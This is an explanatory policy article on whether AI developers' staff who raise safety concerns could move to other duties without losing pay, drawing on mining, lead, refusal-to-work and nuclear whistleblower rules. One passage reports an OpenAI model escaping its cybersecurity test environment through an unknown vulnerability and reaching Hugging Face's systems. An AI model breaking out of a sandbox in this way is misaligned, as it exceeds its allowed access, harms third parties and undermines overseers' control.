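# Moving AI workers who raise safety concerns to other duties without loss of pay

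## What the guarantee is and what problem it addresses

Reassignment with pay retention means that a worker moves to other duties but keeps the pay and standing of the old job. It becomes a guarantee when a law, a contract or a collective agreement obliges the employer to grant it after a defined event. This event, called the trigger, might be a medical finding, the report of a hazard or a refusal to carry on. The certifier is the person or body that decides whether the trigger has occurred. Heavy industry has had such rules for decades. A US coal miner with signs of dust disease can move to a less dusty job at the same rate of pay, and a US factory worker who has to leave lead work on medical grounds keeps earnings and seniority for a set period.

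In AI, the guarantee would let someone who identifies a hazard in a model's development, or who objects to the work on safety grounds, move to another team without losing pay. The analogy with mining is loose. Miners breathe the dust into their own lungs, where a doctor can look for it on an X-ray. An AI engineer is usually worried about harm to other people from a system that may not exist yet, and no comparable test can settle whether the worry is sound.

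The guarantee is meant for a worker who thinks a project is dangerous and cannot get it changed. Currently, that worker can keep working on it, refuse and risk discipline, or resign. Sofia Liguori, for example, a research engineer at Google's AI laboratory, resigned over the company's current military contracts, as Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. (She objected to how customers use the technology, not to a fault in a model.) When a worker resigns, they lose their salary and everyone else loses an informed person inside the company. The second loss matters because outsiders know little about unreleased models. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry and listed whistleblower protection among the main ways to reduce it.

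### Who raises concerns, and about what

Several kinds of worker build a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its day. Researchers devise training methods and study what models have learned. Engineers write and run the training software. Safety testers run evaluations, which are tests for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour, mostly before release. Contractors do some of each kind of work.

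Some testers do not work for the developer in any sense that employment law recognises. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis of the US bill of that name, that outside evaluation organisations often test a developer's model under an unpaid partnership. These organisations' staff may see the most worrying results of anyone, but the developer cannot guarantee them "the same pay" because it does not pay them. Their own employer would have to find them other work.

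In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) give an example from the summer of 2026. During a cybersecurity evaluation, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They consider what would have happened if an employee had spotted the risk beforehand. That employee would have been reporting a forecast, before any injury and quite possibly without any breach of the law, but US protections for private-sector workers mostly cover specific kinds of wrongdoing.

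Other concerns leave more written evidence. Gitau and colleagues mention a developer that reports its evaluation results selectively, an evaluation whose structure predictably understates what a model can do, and a system released after testers flagged substantial risks.

In a hypothetical case, an engineer on a frontier developer's training team believes that a planned training run is not properly isolated from the internet, so the model could reach outside systems during training. She tells her manager, who thinks the safeguards are adequate and overrules her, and the run stays on schedule. She does not want to quit or call a journalist, so she asks to move to a team that has nothing to do with the run, at the same pay. As far as she knows, nobody has broken a law, and she may be wrong about the isolation.

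### What it is easily confused with

Four existing arrangements look as though they might cover her, and it is worth seeing where each one stops.

Anti-retaliation law forbids an employer to punish a worker for a protected report and provides remedies afterwards. A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would extend this protection to AI staff, with reinstatement and double back pay for workers who win their claims. If the bill became law and the engineer's employer complied with it, she would keep her job, salary, standing and place on the training team, but she would still be preparing a run that she thinks is unsafe.

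An entitlement to move might also be easier to prove than retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company alleged misconduct, which she denies, and said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections. Anti-retaliation claims depend on this kind of dispute about motive. An entitlement to move would depend on whether the trigger had occurred, although an employer could still dismiss the worker after the move, and its motive would then be in dispute again.

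The right to refuse is a worker's legal right to decline a task believed to be dangerous, and it may or may not include pay. In Canada, according to a pandemic-era note by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, a worker is entitled to pay while the refusal is investigated. The employer may meanwhile offer the task to a replacement, who has a right to be told about the first refusal and to refuse too. These rules cover a single task for the length of the investigation and don't give the worker a new post. British Columbia's rule comes closest to addressing the engineer's worry because it covers undue hazards to any person, while rules elsewhere in Canada focus on workers' safety. It also makes refusal a duty, since a worker with reasonable cause to see such a hazard must not do the work.

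Refusing work on safety grounds also differs from conscientious objection, which means refusing work that conflicts with one's moral or religious convictions, whether or not it is unsafe. The engineer would willingly go back to the run if somebody fixed the isolation, but no technical fix would have satisfied Liguori.

Paid leave would take the engineer off the run without cutting her salary, but she would have no duties and probably no access to the company's systems. Leave also generally has an end date, after which she would return to the same job. Reassignment keeps her working, which is better for her standing and gives the employer work in return for her salary.

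Severance pay comes when the job ends, often in return for signing an agreement. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case history by a group that supports AI whistleblowers, describes the exit agreements that OpenAI used until 2024. Departing staff who refused to promise never to criticise the company risked losing vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and forecasting there, left in April 2024 and declined to sign. He estimated that the shares at stake made up about 85% of his family's net worth, and press estimates of their value ranged from $1.7 million to $2 million. After the news site Vox published the terms in May, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled anyone's vested shares and would not. Severance and exit terms cover only what people get when they leave, so they don't address the case of an engineer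 who wants to stay.

### Three purposes

This guarantee can protect workers from harm, remove the financial cost of speaking up, or let them stop contributing to work they believe is dangerous. People easily confuse these purposes, and a design that serves one well can fail at another.

The coal-mine rule protects miners' lungs but does little to help them speak up about hazards. A healthy miner who reports a broken ventilation fan has no medical finding to show, and so gets no transfer under the rule.

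Or suppose the engineer's company promises that nobody who reports a hazard will lose pay, but lets management choose where they go next. She reports a hazard and keeps her full pay, but management moves her to the team that prepares data for the same run, so she is still contributing to what she objects to.

A company might let staff leave any project on request, without giving a reason, and keep their salary but not their unvested shares. Under that policy, a worker with a safety concern could leave the project within a week, but she would lose money, perhaps a great deal, and colleagues who see this may become less willing to raise concerns.

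The protective purpose mostly doesn't apply to AI staff. The most likely exception is the contractor who labels violent or sexual material all day, whose position is similar to the lead worker's. The other two purposes call for different triggers. If the aim is to get people to speak up, the guarantee has to depend on a report that reaches somebody able to act on it. If the aim is to spare people from taking part, a quiet refusal is enough, and the company need never learn what was wrong with the run. A worker's departure may not make the run any safer, since somebody else will presumably replace her.

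### The "Right to Warn" letter

AI staff have said publicly what they want from their employers when they disagree about risk, and they asked for something other than reassignment on full pay. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024), an open letter published on 4 June 2024 after the row over OpenAI's exit agreements, called on AI companies to accept four principles. Thirteen people signed it, eleven of them current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Of the seven who gave their names, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind still worked at either company. Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

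The signatories asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with "any vested economic benefit". They also asked for a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They wanted a culture in which current and former staff may raise concerns openly, including to the public, as long as trade secrets are protected. Finally, they asked companies not to retaliate against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

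None of the four principles is a request for reassignment with pay. The closest is the clause on vested benefits, which would protect money a person has already earned, but not their future salary or choice of duties. All four principles concern what people may say, to whom, and which punishments they should be protected from. One plausible reason for the omission is that eight of the thirteen had already left the company in question, so a transfer would not have helped them. Some of them moved to other work by changing employer. William Saunders left OpenAI in February 2024 and Daniel Ziegler left in 2021; according to AIWI, both now work at Anthropic, a rival developer.

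OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. Its spokesperson also pointed to an anonymous hotline for staff. The argument over the first request continues elsewhere. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) describes a protest by Google DeepMind researchers in Britain against a contract clause that imposes a lifetime ban on criticising the company. A Google executive told staff on 30 October 2026 that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. Contracts for new hires no longer include the post-employment part of the clause, but existing contracts are unchanged.

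### How much of this is law

As of late 2026, no jurisdiction appears to have enacted a right specifically for people who develop AI to move to other duties and keep their pay. Laws about AI in the workplace tend to address a different problem. Hunton's *California Expands Workplace AI Regulation* (2026) describes four bills that California's governor signed on 30 September 2026, which deal with automated decisions to discipline or dismiss, layoffs caused by automation, and surveillance of employees. These bills protect workers from an employer's use of AI, whether or not the employer develops AI.

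The federal whistleblower bill was still pending in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), and the bill contains no right to a transfer. Gitau and colleagues propose amendments that include protection for workers who refuse an order they reasonably believe would break the law. Even that protection would not cover the hypothetical engineer, because her company's plan is, as far as she can tell, legal.

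The closest thing to a current proposal comes from a union drive at Google DeepMind in London. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* (2026) listed the workers' demands in May, including an individual right to refuse to contribute to projects on moral grounds. By December, a ballot covering about 1,200 employees was approaching, and Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reported that the organisers want a collective agreement to include a right to refuse certain projects. This would be a right of conscientious objection, and the demand arose from military contracts. A right to refuse does not by itself guarantee a transfer to other duties or continued pay, so a negotiator would have to add both.

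Everything beyond that is an analogy to rules for mines and factories. Those rules apply when a doctor can find a medical sign in the worker's body, and the analogy extends them to AI workers who raise safety concerns but have nothing medically wrong with them.

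## How transfer with pay works in mines and factories

### The coal miner's option

Section 203(b) of the Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act of 1969 gave coal miners a right to move to less dusty work. An explosion at Farmington, West Virginia, had killed 78 miners the year before. *Who Pays the Price?* (Perkins, Shelton and Kuhnline, 2026), a report from two Appalachian advocacy groups and a university, describes how miners, their wives and doctors then campaigned together for a federal law. The Act also limited dust in mine air and set up medical screening for pneumoconiosis, or black lung, an incurable disease caused by inhaling dust. In 1981 a fuller set of regulations, Part 90, replaced section 203(b), and miners now know the transfer right as Part 90.

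According to Perkins and colleagues, the disease affected about 30% of long-serving miners before the Act and about 5% by the late 1990s, a fall they credit mainly to the dust limits. They report that it has since risen to 32.5% among long-serving miners in Central Appalachia. These figures do not isolate the effect of the transfer right.

The process starts with a chest X-ray, which mine operators must provide to new and current miners at approved medical facilities under the eCFR's *Specifications for Medical Examinations of Coal Miners*. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research agency, approves the facilities and decides whether a miner has evidence of the disease.

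Doctors grade the X-rays on an international scale with four main categories, from 0 (no disease) to 3, and record a second choice beside the first. A grade of 0/1 means the reader considered category 1 but settled on 0, and 1/0 means the opposite. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Transfer of affected miner to less dusty area* sets the threshold at 1/0, so a miner qualifies at the lowest grade that a reader would call disease. NIOSH can also accept other evidence, such as a CT scan or a lung biopsy, according to guidance for miners from MSHA, the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration.

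NIOSH then writes to the miner, who decides whether to claim the option. MSHA's leaflet for miners, *Awareness, Accessibility, Assurance Steps to Exercise Part 90 Rights*, explains that the letter comes with a form and a prepaid envelope. If the miner mails the form, MSHA notifies the operator. A miner who ignores it can still claim the right later. The examination is free and confidential, and the operator may not demand a copy of the results. But claiming the option still reveals to the operator that the miner has signs of the disease, because only miners with such signs can claim it.

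The operator has 20 calendar days from MSHA's notice to tell MSHA's district manager in writing which job the miner will do from day 21. The air in that job must meet a stricter dust limit from that day, but until then the miner may still be breathing as much dust as before. According to the leaflet, the operator must also take five valid dust samples in the 15 days after the 20-day period, while the miner does normal work.

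The miner has a right to cleaner air, but not always to a different job. The operator can keep the miner in the present job if its dust level already meets the limit or can be lowered enough to meet it.

### The current text and dust limit

The limit is 0.5 milligrams of respirable dust (dust fine enough to reach deep into the lungs) per cubic metre of air, averaged over each shift. That is a third of the 1.5 milligrams allowed for other underground coal miners. Earlier versions of Part 90 set this limit at 1.0 milligrams.

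The Code of Federal Regulations' *Mandatory Health Standards* now prints wording from a 2024 rule on silica, the mineral in sandstone that makes mine dust especially harmful. But a federal appeals court suspended compliance with that rule in April 2025, three days before the new coal wording was due to take effect. MSHA confirmed in an April bulletin, *Silica Enforcement for Metal and Nonmetal and Coal Mines* (2026), that it still enforces the older wording of most of Part 90, including the sections on eligibility, dust, transfers and waiver.

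The change makes only a modest practical difference to a miner claiming the option. The older wording has also set the dust limit at 0.5 milligrams since August 2016. It controls silica by lowering that limit when the dust contains much quartz, whereas the 2024 rule moved silica into a separate standard. MSHA's list does not include the section on pay, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Respirable dust standard* shows no 2024 amendment to that section. More changes may follow. Grist's *As black lung disease surges, the Trump administration proposes ‘deregulatory’ protections* describes a revised silica rule that MSHA proposed on 12 November 2026, with comments open until 11 January.

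### Where the miner goes and what the miner earns

An operator that moves a miner to meet the dust limit must use an existing position at the same mine, on the same shift or shift rotation, unless the miner agrees in writing to a different mine, a different shift or a newly created job. Without this rule, an operator could technically comply by offering a night shift two counties away, and many miners would presumably give up the right. However, if the miner's job already meets the dust limit and the operator has another reason for the move, such as a reduction in the workforce, it may move the miner to another shift or mine without consent.

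The operator must pay the miner at least the regular rate he or she received immediately before claiming the option. The same minimum applies at every later transfer. The miner also gets any raises given to the new job's classification.

Suppose a miner who earns $40 an hour at the coal face moves to a job that normally pays $32 and still gets $40. If the operator later raises pay for the new job by $1, the miner gets $41. If it raises coal-face pay by $3 instead, the miner gets none of the increase, and the gap between the miner's pay and that of former workmates could become large over a decade. The rule protects the miner's rate of pay, so a miner who used to work a lot of overtime and moves to a job without any would apparently take home less without the operator breaking the rule.

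The regulations cover some disputes about which rate counts. If a miner has spent two months or more in a temporary job before claiming the option, pay can't fall below the higher of the temporary and regular rates. After less than two months, the operator can use the regular rate. Another dispute went to the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission (FMSHRC), the independent tribunal for such cases. Rochester and Pittsburgh Coal had cut Leonard Edwards's pay after he claimed the option, arguing that his earlier rate had been a mistake. FMSHRC (1990) held that the protected rate is whatever the miner was actually and regularly receiving, even if it was set by mistake, and the civil penalty was $78.

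A pay cut can also count as retaliation. In a case before FMSHRC, the Secretary of Labor alleged that a company called Panther Creek had reduced a miner's regular rate of pay because he asserted his Part 90 rights. The Secretary brought the claim under the general anti-retaliation section of mine-safety law, which is separate from the specific pay rule. A miner in this position can also rely on the pay rule alone, without proving the company's motive.

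If the government later finds that it told a miner he or she was eligible by mistake, the operator must still keep the miner in the new job at the protected pay until the two sides agree otherwise in writing or the miner's old occupation opens up again on the old shift. If it opens up, the operator must offer the miner that position in writing, and a miner who doesn't accept within 15 days loses the protection. In the meantime, the operator bears the cost of the mistake, so a miner who relied on it honestly doesn't suffer. AI companies would need a similar rule, since honest warnings about a model will sometimes turn out to be wrong.

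### Giving up the option

A miner can waive the option in writing. A miner also loses it by applying for and accepting a job they know is too dusty, or by refusing a suitable job at the same mine after sampling shows that their current job exceeds the dust limit. In any of these cases, the miner can claim the option again at any time while employed at a coal mine, and MSHA's leaflet sets no limit on how often.

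Pay protection can lapse separately. Once the operator has placed miners in jobs that meet the dust limit, those who ask for and accept a different job simply because they prefer it lose the right to their old rate of pay. The guarantee covers only moves that the dust makes necessary.

### Medical removal protection for lead

In November 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates most US workplaces other than mines, issued a standard for factory work with lead. The standard's guarantee for workers who have to leave lead work is called medical removal protection.

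Lung scarring from coal dust is permanent, but the amount of lead in the blood usually falls over weeks or months once exposure stops, although lead stored in bone can slow the decline. OSHA could therefore treat removal from lead work as temporary and plan for the worker's return.

Blood tests are the main trigger for removal. The employer must remove a worker when a routine test and a follow-up test both show at least 60 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood. The employer must also remove a worker who averages at least 50 micrograms across the last three tests or all tests in the past six months, whichever covers the longer period, unless the latest test is 40 or lower. This second rule covers workers whose level stays high without any single alarming result. A separate standard for construction requires removal when a routine test and a follow-up both show at least 50 micrograms.

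Removal means leaving any job where lead in the air reaches OSHA's action level. The construction and factory standards both set this at 30 micrograms per cubic metre, averaged over an eight-hour day and ignoring any protection from a respirator. The worker can go back after two consecutive tests show that blood lead has fallen to 40 micrograms per decilitre. Since these blood-lead thresholds were set, research has linked lower levels to harm. In 2022 OSHA published an advance notice, the first formal step towards new rules, on the blood-lead level for medical removal.

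There is also a trigger that depends on a doctor's judgement instead of a number. The employer must remove a worker whose medical condition makes lead exposure unusually risky, even if the blood tests are below the thresholds. Two people can disagree about that, so the standard provides a way to settle it:

1. The employer chooses and pays for the first doctor.
2. The worker may then choose a second doctor to review the findings. The employer can require the worker to start this within 15 days.
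3. If the two doctors disagree and cannot resolve it between themselves, they choose a third on behalf of the two sides.
4. The employer must follow the third doctor's findings, unless it and the worker agree to follow one of the others.

The employer pays for every stage and may remove the worker on the advice of any of the doctors involved, without waiting for the last opinion. This procedure is probably the most useful part of these older schemes for AI, because it deals with disagreement between experts. But it depends on the three doctors sharing a body of medical knowledge, and three AI researchers who examine the same training run may have much less knowledge in common.

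### What a removed lead worker keeps

Under the lead standard, a removed worker keeps "earnings, seniority, and other employment rights" and benefits as though the removal had not happened. This is broader than the protection for miners under Part 90, which preserves the pay rate from the day before the miner claimed the option. The lead standard bases pay on what the worker would be earning now in the old job, so the worker should receive any raise given to that job during the removal. The wording does not make clear what counts as "earnings", as a later dispute involving the metals company St. Joe Resources showed.

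The obligation applies even if the factory has no job with low enough exposure, in which case the employer may have to send the worker home and keep paying. The employer can subtract from these payments any workers' compensation for lost earnings, and any wages from another job that the worker could take only because of the removal. It can also make the payments conditional on follow-up medical tests.

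The benefits last up to 18 months for each removal but can continue longer. If a worker's blood lead still hasn't fallen enough by then, the employer must arrange a medical examination to decide whether the worker can return. Payments continue until the worker goes back or the doctors conclude that he or she can never safely do so. A worker who can never return may have to rely on workers' compensation. The people whom lead has harmed most can therefore lose protection that people with temporary problems keep.

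Part 90 lets a miner whose X-ray shows scarring decide whether to keep working at the coal face. By contrast, an employer must remove a lead worker who is over the threshold, even if the worker wants to stay. But OSHA requires employers only to offer the blood test and doesn't require workers to take it, so a worker could avoid removal by declining the test.

### Why regulators required the pay

In 1978, OSHA reasoned that medical surveillance was necessary because air measurements alone cannot show how much lead a person has absorbed. Surveillance works only if workers take part and tell the truth. A worker who expects a bad result to reduce or end their wages has a reason to skip the test, which is much of the case for paying removed workers.

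Making the test compulsory would not have solved this. Doctors learn about several early symptoms of lead poisoning, such as headaches, tiredness and stomach pain, mostly by asking, and workers can deny having them. Workers can also manipulate the blood test by taking certain drugs that bind to lead and help the body excrete it. The standard forbids employers to arrange for the preventive use of these drugs, which can be dangerous and can make a contaminated workplace look safe.

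OSHA's second reason was to give employers an incentive to clean their air. A company that can remove workers without paying them can leave its air dirty and rotate people through it. If it has to pay both the removed worker and a replacement, cleaner air becomes the cheaper choice in more cases. OSHA also considered it fair for the business that caused the lead exposure to bear its cost.

The evidence for the first argument came largely from testimony at OSHA's hearings, where workers and union representatives described the fear of losing pay. It did not come from a controlled comparison of factories with and without the guarantee, but the reasoning is still persuasive because it assumes only that people protect their income. Coal mining suggests that losing pay is not the only thing that keeps people away. Miners have had pay protection for more than half a century, yet MSHA calls Part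 90 "significantly underused". (Staff cuts at NIOSH also interrupted the screening in 2025.)

The first argument applies to AI staff better than the medical details do. An engineer who notices a badly designed test, like a worker with stomach pain, has information her employer cannot easily get any other way. She may keep quiet if she expects to lose money by mentioning it. But this is an analogy, and OSHA's hearings provide no evidence about engineers.

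### Two court decisions

The lead industry challenged the standard in *United Steelworkers v. Marshall*, which the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia decided in 1980. The industry objected to medical removal protection, arguing that a safety agency had no authority to set wages. It pointed to a clause in the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 that stops the Act from superseding or affecting workers' compensation law, and argued that paying workers affected by lead created a rival compensation scheme.

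The court upheld the guarantee. The Act allows OSHA to require whatever is "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe or healthful employment, and the judges read this broadly. They accepted that pay affects whether workers take part in testing, that testing helps to prevent disease, and that OSHA had enough evidence for both links. They read the clause on workers' compensation narrowly. It stops OSHA rules from being used to override state compensation claims, but it allows rules that change how often workers need to make them. The test in this part of the decision is whether the payment reasonably serves a health purpose and the record supports the connection.

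A year later, the Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan*, setting aside a similar wage guarantee. The case concerned OSHA's standard for cotton dust, which causes a lung disease in textile workers. The standard required employers to move workers who could not wear a respirator to a less dusty position, if one was available, without loss of pay. The Court upheld most of the standard, and people remember the case mainly for its ruling that OSHA need not weigh costs against benefits when it sets limits for toxic substances.

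When OSHA issued the cotton-dust standard, it justified the guarantee as a way to spare workers the economic harm of being unable to wear a respirator. The Court rejected that justification because the Act gives OSHA power over health and safety, but no general power to correct unfairness to employees. In court the government offered a better argument, that the guarantee served health, but the justices would not uphold a rule for a reason the agency had not given when it made the rule. They left open whether OSHA could require such a guarantee if it properly explained the health purpose.

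The two decisions are compatible because OSHA had explained in the lead standard, but not in the cotton standard, why wages affect health. The Supreme Court declined in 1981 to hear the lead industry's appeal, which left the lead guarantee in force. OSHA later revised the cotton-dust standard, and the current version again protects the pay of workers who move because they cannot use a respirator.

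Both cases limit what an agency can do under a particular statute, but they don't limit Congress, which wrote the miners' pay guarantee into the 1969 Act itself. An AI regulator with a general power to make safety rules would probably face a similar test and have to show that maintaining the pay of workers who transfer makes AI development safer, not just that it is fair to the engineer. OSHA looks poorly suited to making such a rule because its statute is about safe and healthful employment, and the engineer in the earlier example is worried about people outside the company.

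### A British comparison, and what the schemes share

In Great Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 provides pay during medical suspension, when health regulations on lead, ionising radiation or hazardous chemicals require an employer to take someone off the work. A doctor appointed by the safety regulator typically makes that decision. Employees with at least a month's service receive normal pay for up to 26 weeks, unless they unreasonably refuse suitable alternative work. The right covers only people who are fit for other work, so anyone too ill to work at all has to rely on sick pay. The employer may offer a transfer, but the main protection is paid time off, whereas Part 90 starts by changing where the miner works.

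In all of these schemes, a measurement such as an X-ray grade or a blood-lead level triggers the transfer. The measurement can be wrong, but both sides can check it, and the worker doesn't have to persuade a manager that the job is dangerous. Someone other than the manager also certifies the result. NIOSH is independent of the mine. The British doctor is less independent, because the employer engages and pays the doctor, although the safety regulator makes the appointment. Under the American lead standard, the employer chooses the first doctor, though the worker's right to a second opinion partly makes up for this.

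The worker also has a safer place to go. Regulators can define one because they know what the hazard is and can measure it in the air, down to half a milligram. Where no such place exists, the American lead worker and the British employee can still be paid at home. Every scheme guarantees minimum pay after the move, which can be the old rate with some raises, the full earnings of the old job, or a normal week's pay.

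A time limit is common but not universal. Lead workers ordinarily have 18 months and British employees 26 weeks, because the regulators expected most of them to recover and go back. The coal miner's right has no end date, since black lung doesn't heal. How long an AI worker's transfer should last would also depend on whether the hazard can be fixed. An engineer who leaves a training run because of poor isolation might need other work for a few weeks, until somebody fixes it, while a colleague who thinks the whole project is unsafe may never want to return.

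## When a report is the trigger, and when a transfer is a punishment

Under Part 90, NIOSH, not the mine operator, decides whether a miner qualifies. If the trigger is instead a report from the engineer who thinks her company's training run is badly isolated, someone has to judge whether the report is good enough, and the manager who would normally do that has already overruled her.

A rule of this kind must also specify how well founded a worker's concern has to be for her to be protected. A strict rule would require the hazard to be real, so she couldn't know whether she was protected until an investigation ended. A more lenient rule would require only that a reasonable engineer with the same information would have believed in the hazard, or that she honestly believed in it herself. The most lenient rule would protect anyone who files a report. Strict rules deter people with honest doubts,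 who are probably the people a company most needs to hear from. The most lenient rule would let people leave a dull project by filing a report, although moving to another job at the same pay is only a small benefit.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) makes recommendations for a hypothetical AI project run by the US government. It suggests widening an existing whistleblower rule, which requires a "substantial and specific danger", to cover a reasonable belief that disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. It also recommends a channel for resolving safety disputes raised by technical staff, with a surrogate to represent the dissenter and preserve anonymity. That anonymity would be hard to keep if the dissenter were transferred, since colleagues notice when someone changes teams.

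The engineer's report also concerns danger to other people, whereas the best-known American law on refusing work concerns danger to the person who refuses.

### Whirlpool and the right to refuse

The leading case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), began at a Whirlpool appliance factory in Marion, Ohio. Overhead conveyors carried parts around the plant, and a wire-mesh screen about 20 feet above the floor caught whatever fell off. Maintenance workers spent several hours a week on the screen, usually standing on its iron frames but sometimes stepping onto the mesh. Several workers had fallen partly through it, and one had fallen all the way to the floor and survived. The company began installing heavier mesh in 1973. On 28 June 1974 a worker fell to his death through a section that still had the old mesh.

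The company then banned maintenance staff from standing on the screen or its frames. Two of them, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, still thought the screen was unsafe and raised it with the maintenance superintendent on 7 July. Two days later they asked the plant's safety director how to contact the local OSHA office. He told them they "had better stop and think" about what they were doing, but gave them the details, and Deemer called OSHA that day. On the next night's shift, their foreman ordered them to work on a section of the old screen, apparently against the company's ban. When they refused, the company sent them home without pay for the remaining six hours and put written reprimands in their files.

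OSHA's regulation, in the wording that the Court reviewed, began by denying that workers have any general right to walk off a job they think is unsafe. They should normally tell the employer or ask for an inspection, and an employer that disciplines someone for refusing will not ordinarily have broken the law. There was an exception for a worker who met all of these conditions:

- The worker refuses in good faith and has no reasonable alternative.
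- A reasonable person in the same position would conclude that there is a real danger of death or serious injury.
- There is too little time to remove the danger through the usual enforcement process.
- The worker has, where possible, asked the employer to correct the danger and failed to get it corrected.

The trial court found that the two men's refusal met this standard but held that OSHA had no power to create the exception. An appeals court disagreed, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the regulation. The justices thought it would be strange if a law meant to prevent deaths forbade workers to avoid a danger when they had no other reasonable choice.

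The right only lets workers avoid a danger to themselves. They can't use it to order the employer to fix the danger or move other people away from it. A worker who uses it can also lose the protection, and the job, if a court later decides that the refusal was unreasonable or in bad faith.

The engineer would meet the last condition, since she has told her manager and he has said no, but she would fail others. The danger is mostly to people outside the company, and if the run is still weeks away, she has time to seek help elsewhere, though it is less clear where, since OSHA's inspectors deal with dangers to workers. Deemer and Cornwell could also point to a colleague's death two weeks earlier, while her evidence would be a network configuration and her opinion of it.

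She might have a stronger claim if she acted with colleagues. Open Casebook's *Rights to refuse dangerous work and the NLRA* describes separate protection under the National Labor Relations Act for employees who act together over working conditions, whether or not they have a union. The standard example is seven workers who went home from a freezing aluminium plant in January 1959. A group of engineers could try this argument, but they would have to connect their refusal to their own working conditions, and a model's access to outside computers isn't obviously one of them.

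### Pay for work not done

*Whirlpool* is often said to have settled the question of pay. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor and the Supreme Court* (1981) said that employers need not pay workers for the time they refuse to work. CWA's *Right to Refuse Unsafe Work*, a communications workers' union guide, advises members not to expect pay unless their contract provides for it.

That is sensible advice, but the Court's ruling was a little narrower. The justices held that the regulation doesn't itself require employers to pay people who refuse. It forbids discrimination, which they defined as treating a worker less favourably than others in a similar situation. The reprimands were clearly discrimination, but the justices left the trial court to decide whether withholding six hours' pay was too.

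In explaining the decision, they discussed a proposal that Congress dropped in 1970 while writing the Occupational Safety and Health Act. A bill sponsored by Representative Daniels of New Jersey would have let workers stay away from some toxic substances without losing pay. The federal health department first had to find that a substance was potentially harmful at the concentration in use. Sixty days after that finding, the employer could expose workers to the substance only if it had warned them about the hazard and given them protective equipment. Otherwise, they could stay away at their regular pay for as long as the danger lasted.

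The House committee's report explained that employers could give these workers other, permitted work in the meantime, so they wouldn't be paying for nothing. In effect, this was reassignment with pay retention, eight years before the lead standard. But the proposal became known as "strike with pay", which leaves out the other work. Daniels offered to delete it, complaining that people had generally misunderstood it, and the House passed a rival bill without it. In the Senate, the sponsor of the successful bill said his committee had preferred a right to request inspections over "endless disputes" about who could walk off with full pay. A proposal for AI staff could easily meet the same objection, so it would help to say from the start that the worker keeps working.

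Canada's federal labour code does provide pay. An employee can refuse work on reasonable grounds if it presents a danger to that employee or another one. Unless a collective agreement provides otherwise, employees affected by the stoppage are paid as if they were at work until the job resumes or their shift ends, whichever comes first. In the meantime, the employer can assign them reasonable alternative work. It can reclaim the wages only if the employee is found to have known that nothing justified the refusal and has exhausted every means of challenging that finding.

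A Canadian worker therefore loses nothing by making an honest mistake about the danger, whereas an American who misjudges it may lose the job. But the code applies mainly to federally regulated industries, such as banking, telecommunications and transport between provinces, so most private AI developers in Canada would come under provincial rules. The code also covers danger to employees, so an engineer worried about danger to the public would have trouble using it.

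### The nuclear industry's holding period

Nuclear power is a closer match for AI here, because a worker who reports a fault in a reactor is often worried about people who live nearby. In 1994 a review team at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, proposed a "holding period" for workers who say their employer has punished them for raising a safety concern. The employer would maintain or restore their pay and benefits until the dispute was resolved. The Commission's *Freedom of Employees in the Nuclear Industry To Raise Safety Concerns* (1996) made the idea official guidance but described participation as "entirely voluntary" for both sides.

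An allegation of retaliation triggers the holding period. A nuclear worker who has a safety concern but doesn't allege retaliation gets nothing from it. If AI companies copied it exactly, the engineer could use it if the company suspended her for objecting, but not just to leave the training run.

The Commission soon considered making holding periods compulsory, partly because of the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017), investigators found that safety problems had built up there because workers feared retaliation for reporting them. The Commission fined the plant's owner a then-record $2.1 million, and the cost of repairs and idle reactors nearly bankrupted the company.

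The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Safety-Conscious Work Environment* (1997) asked for public comment on a rule that would let the Commission impose a holding-period policy on plants where staff had become afraid to speak. It would have worked like this:

1. A worker complains to the employer about retaliation. The employer maintains the worker's pay and benefits while it investigates, negotiates with the worker and reaches a decision.
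2. Payments continue for two weeks after the decision, so the worker has time to complain to the Department of Labor.
3. If the worker does so, payments continue until the department makes a finding from its initial investigation.

Workers who lost their case would keep the money. The Commission acknowledged that employers might find this unfair, but thought the benefit to the workplace justified it. It worried mainly that other employees might see a colleague lose her income after raising a concern and decide to keep quiet. To prevent that, the pay has to continue while nobody knows who is right.

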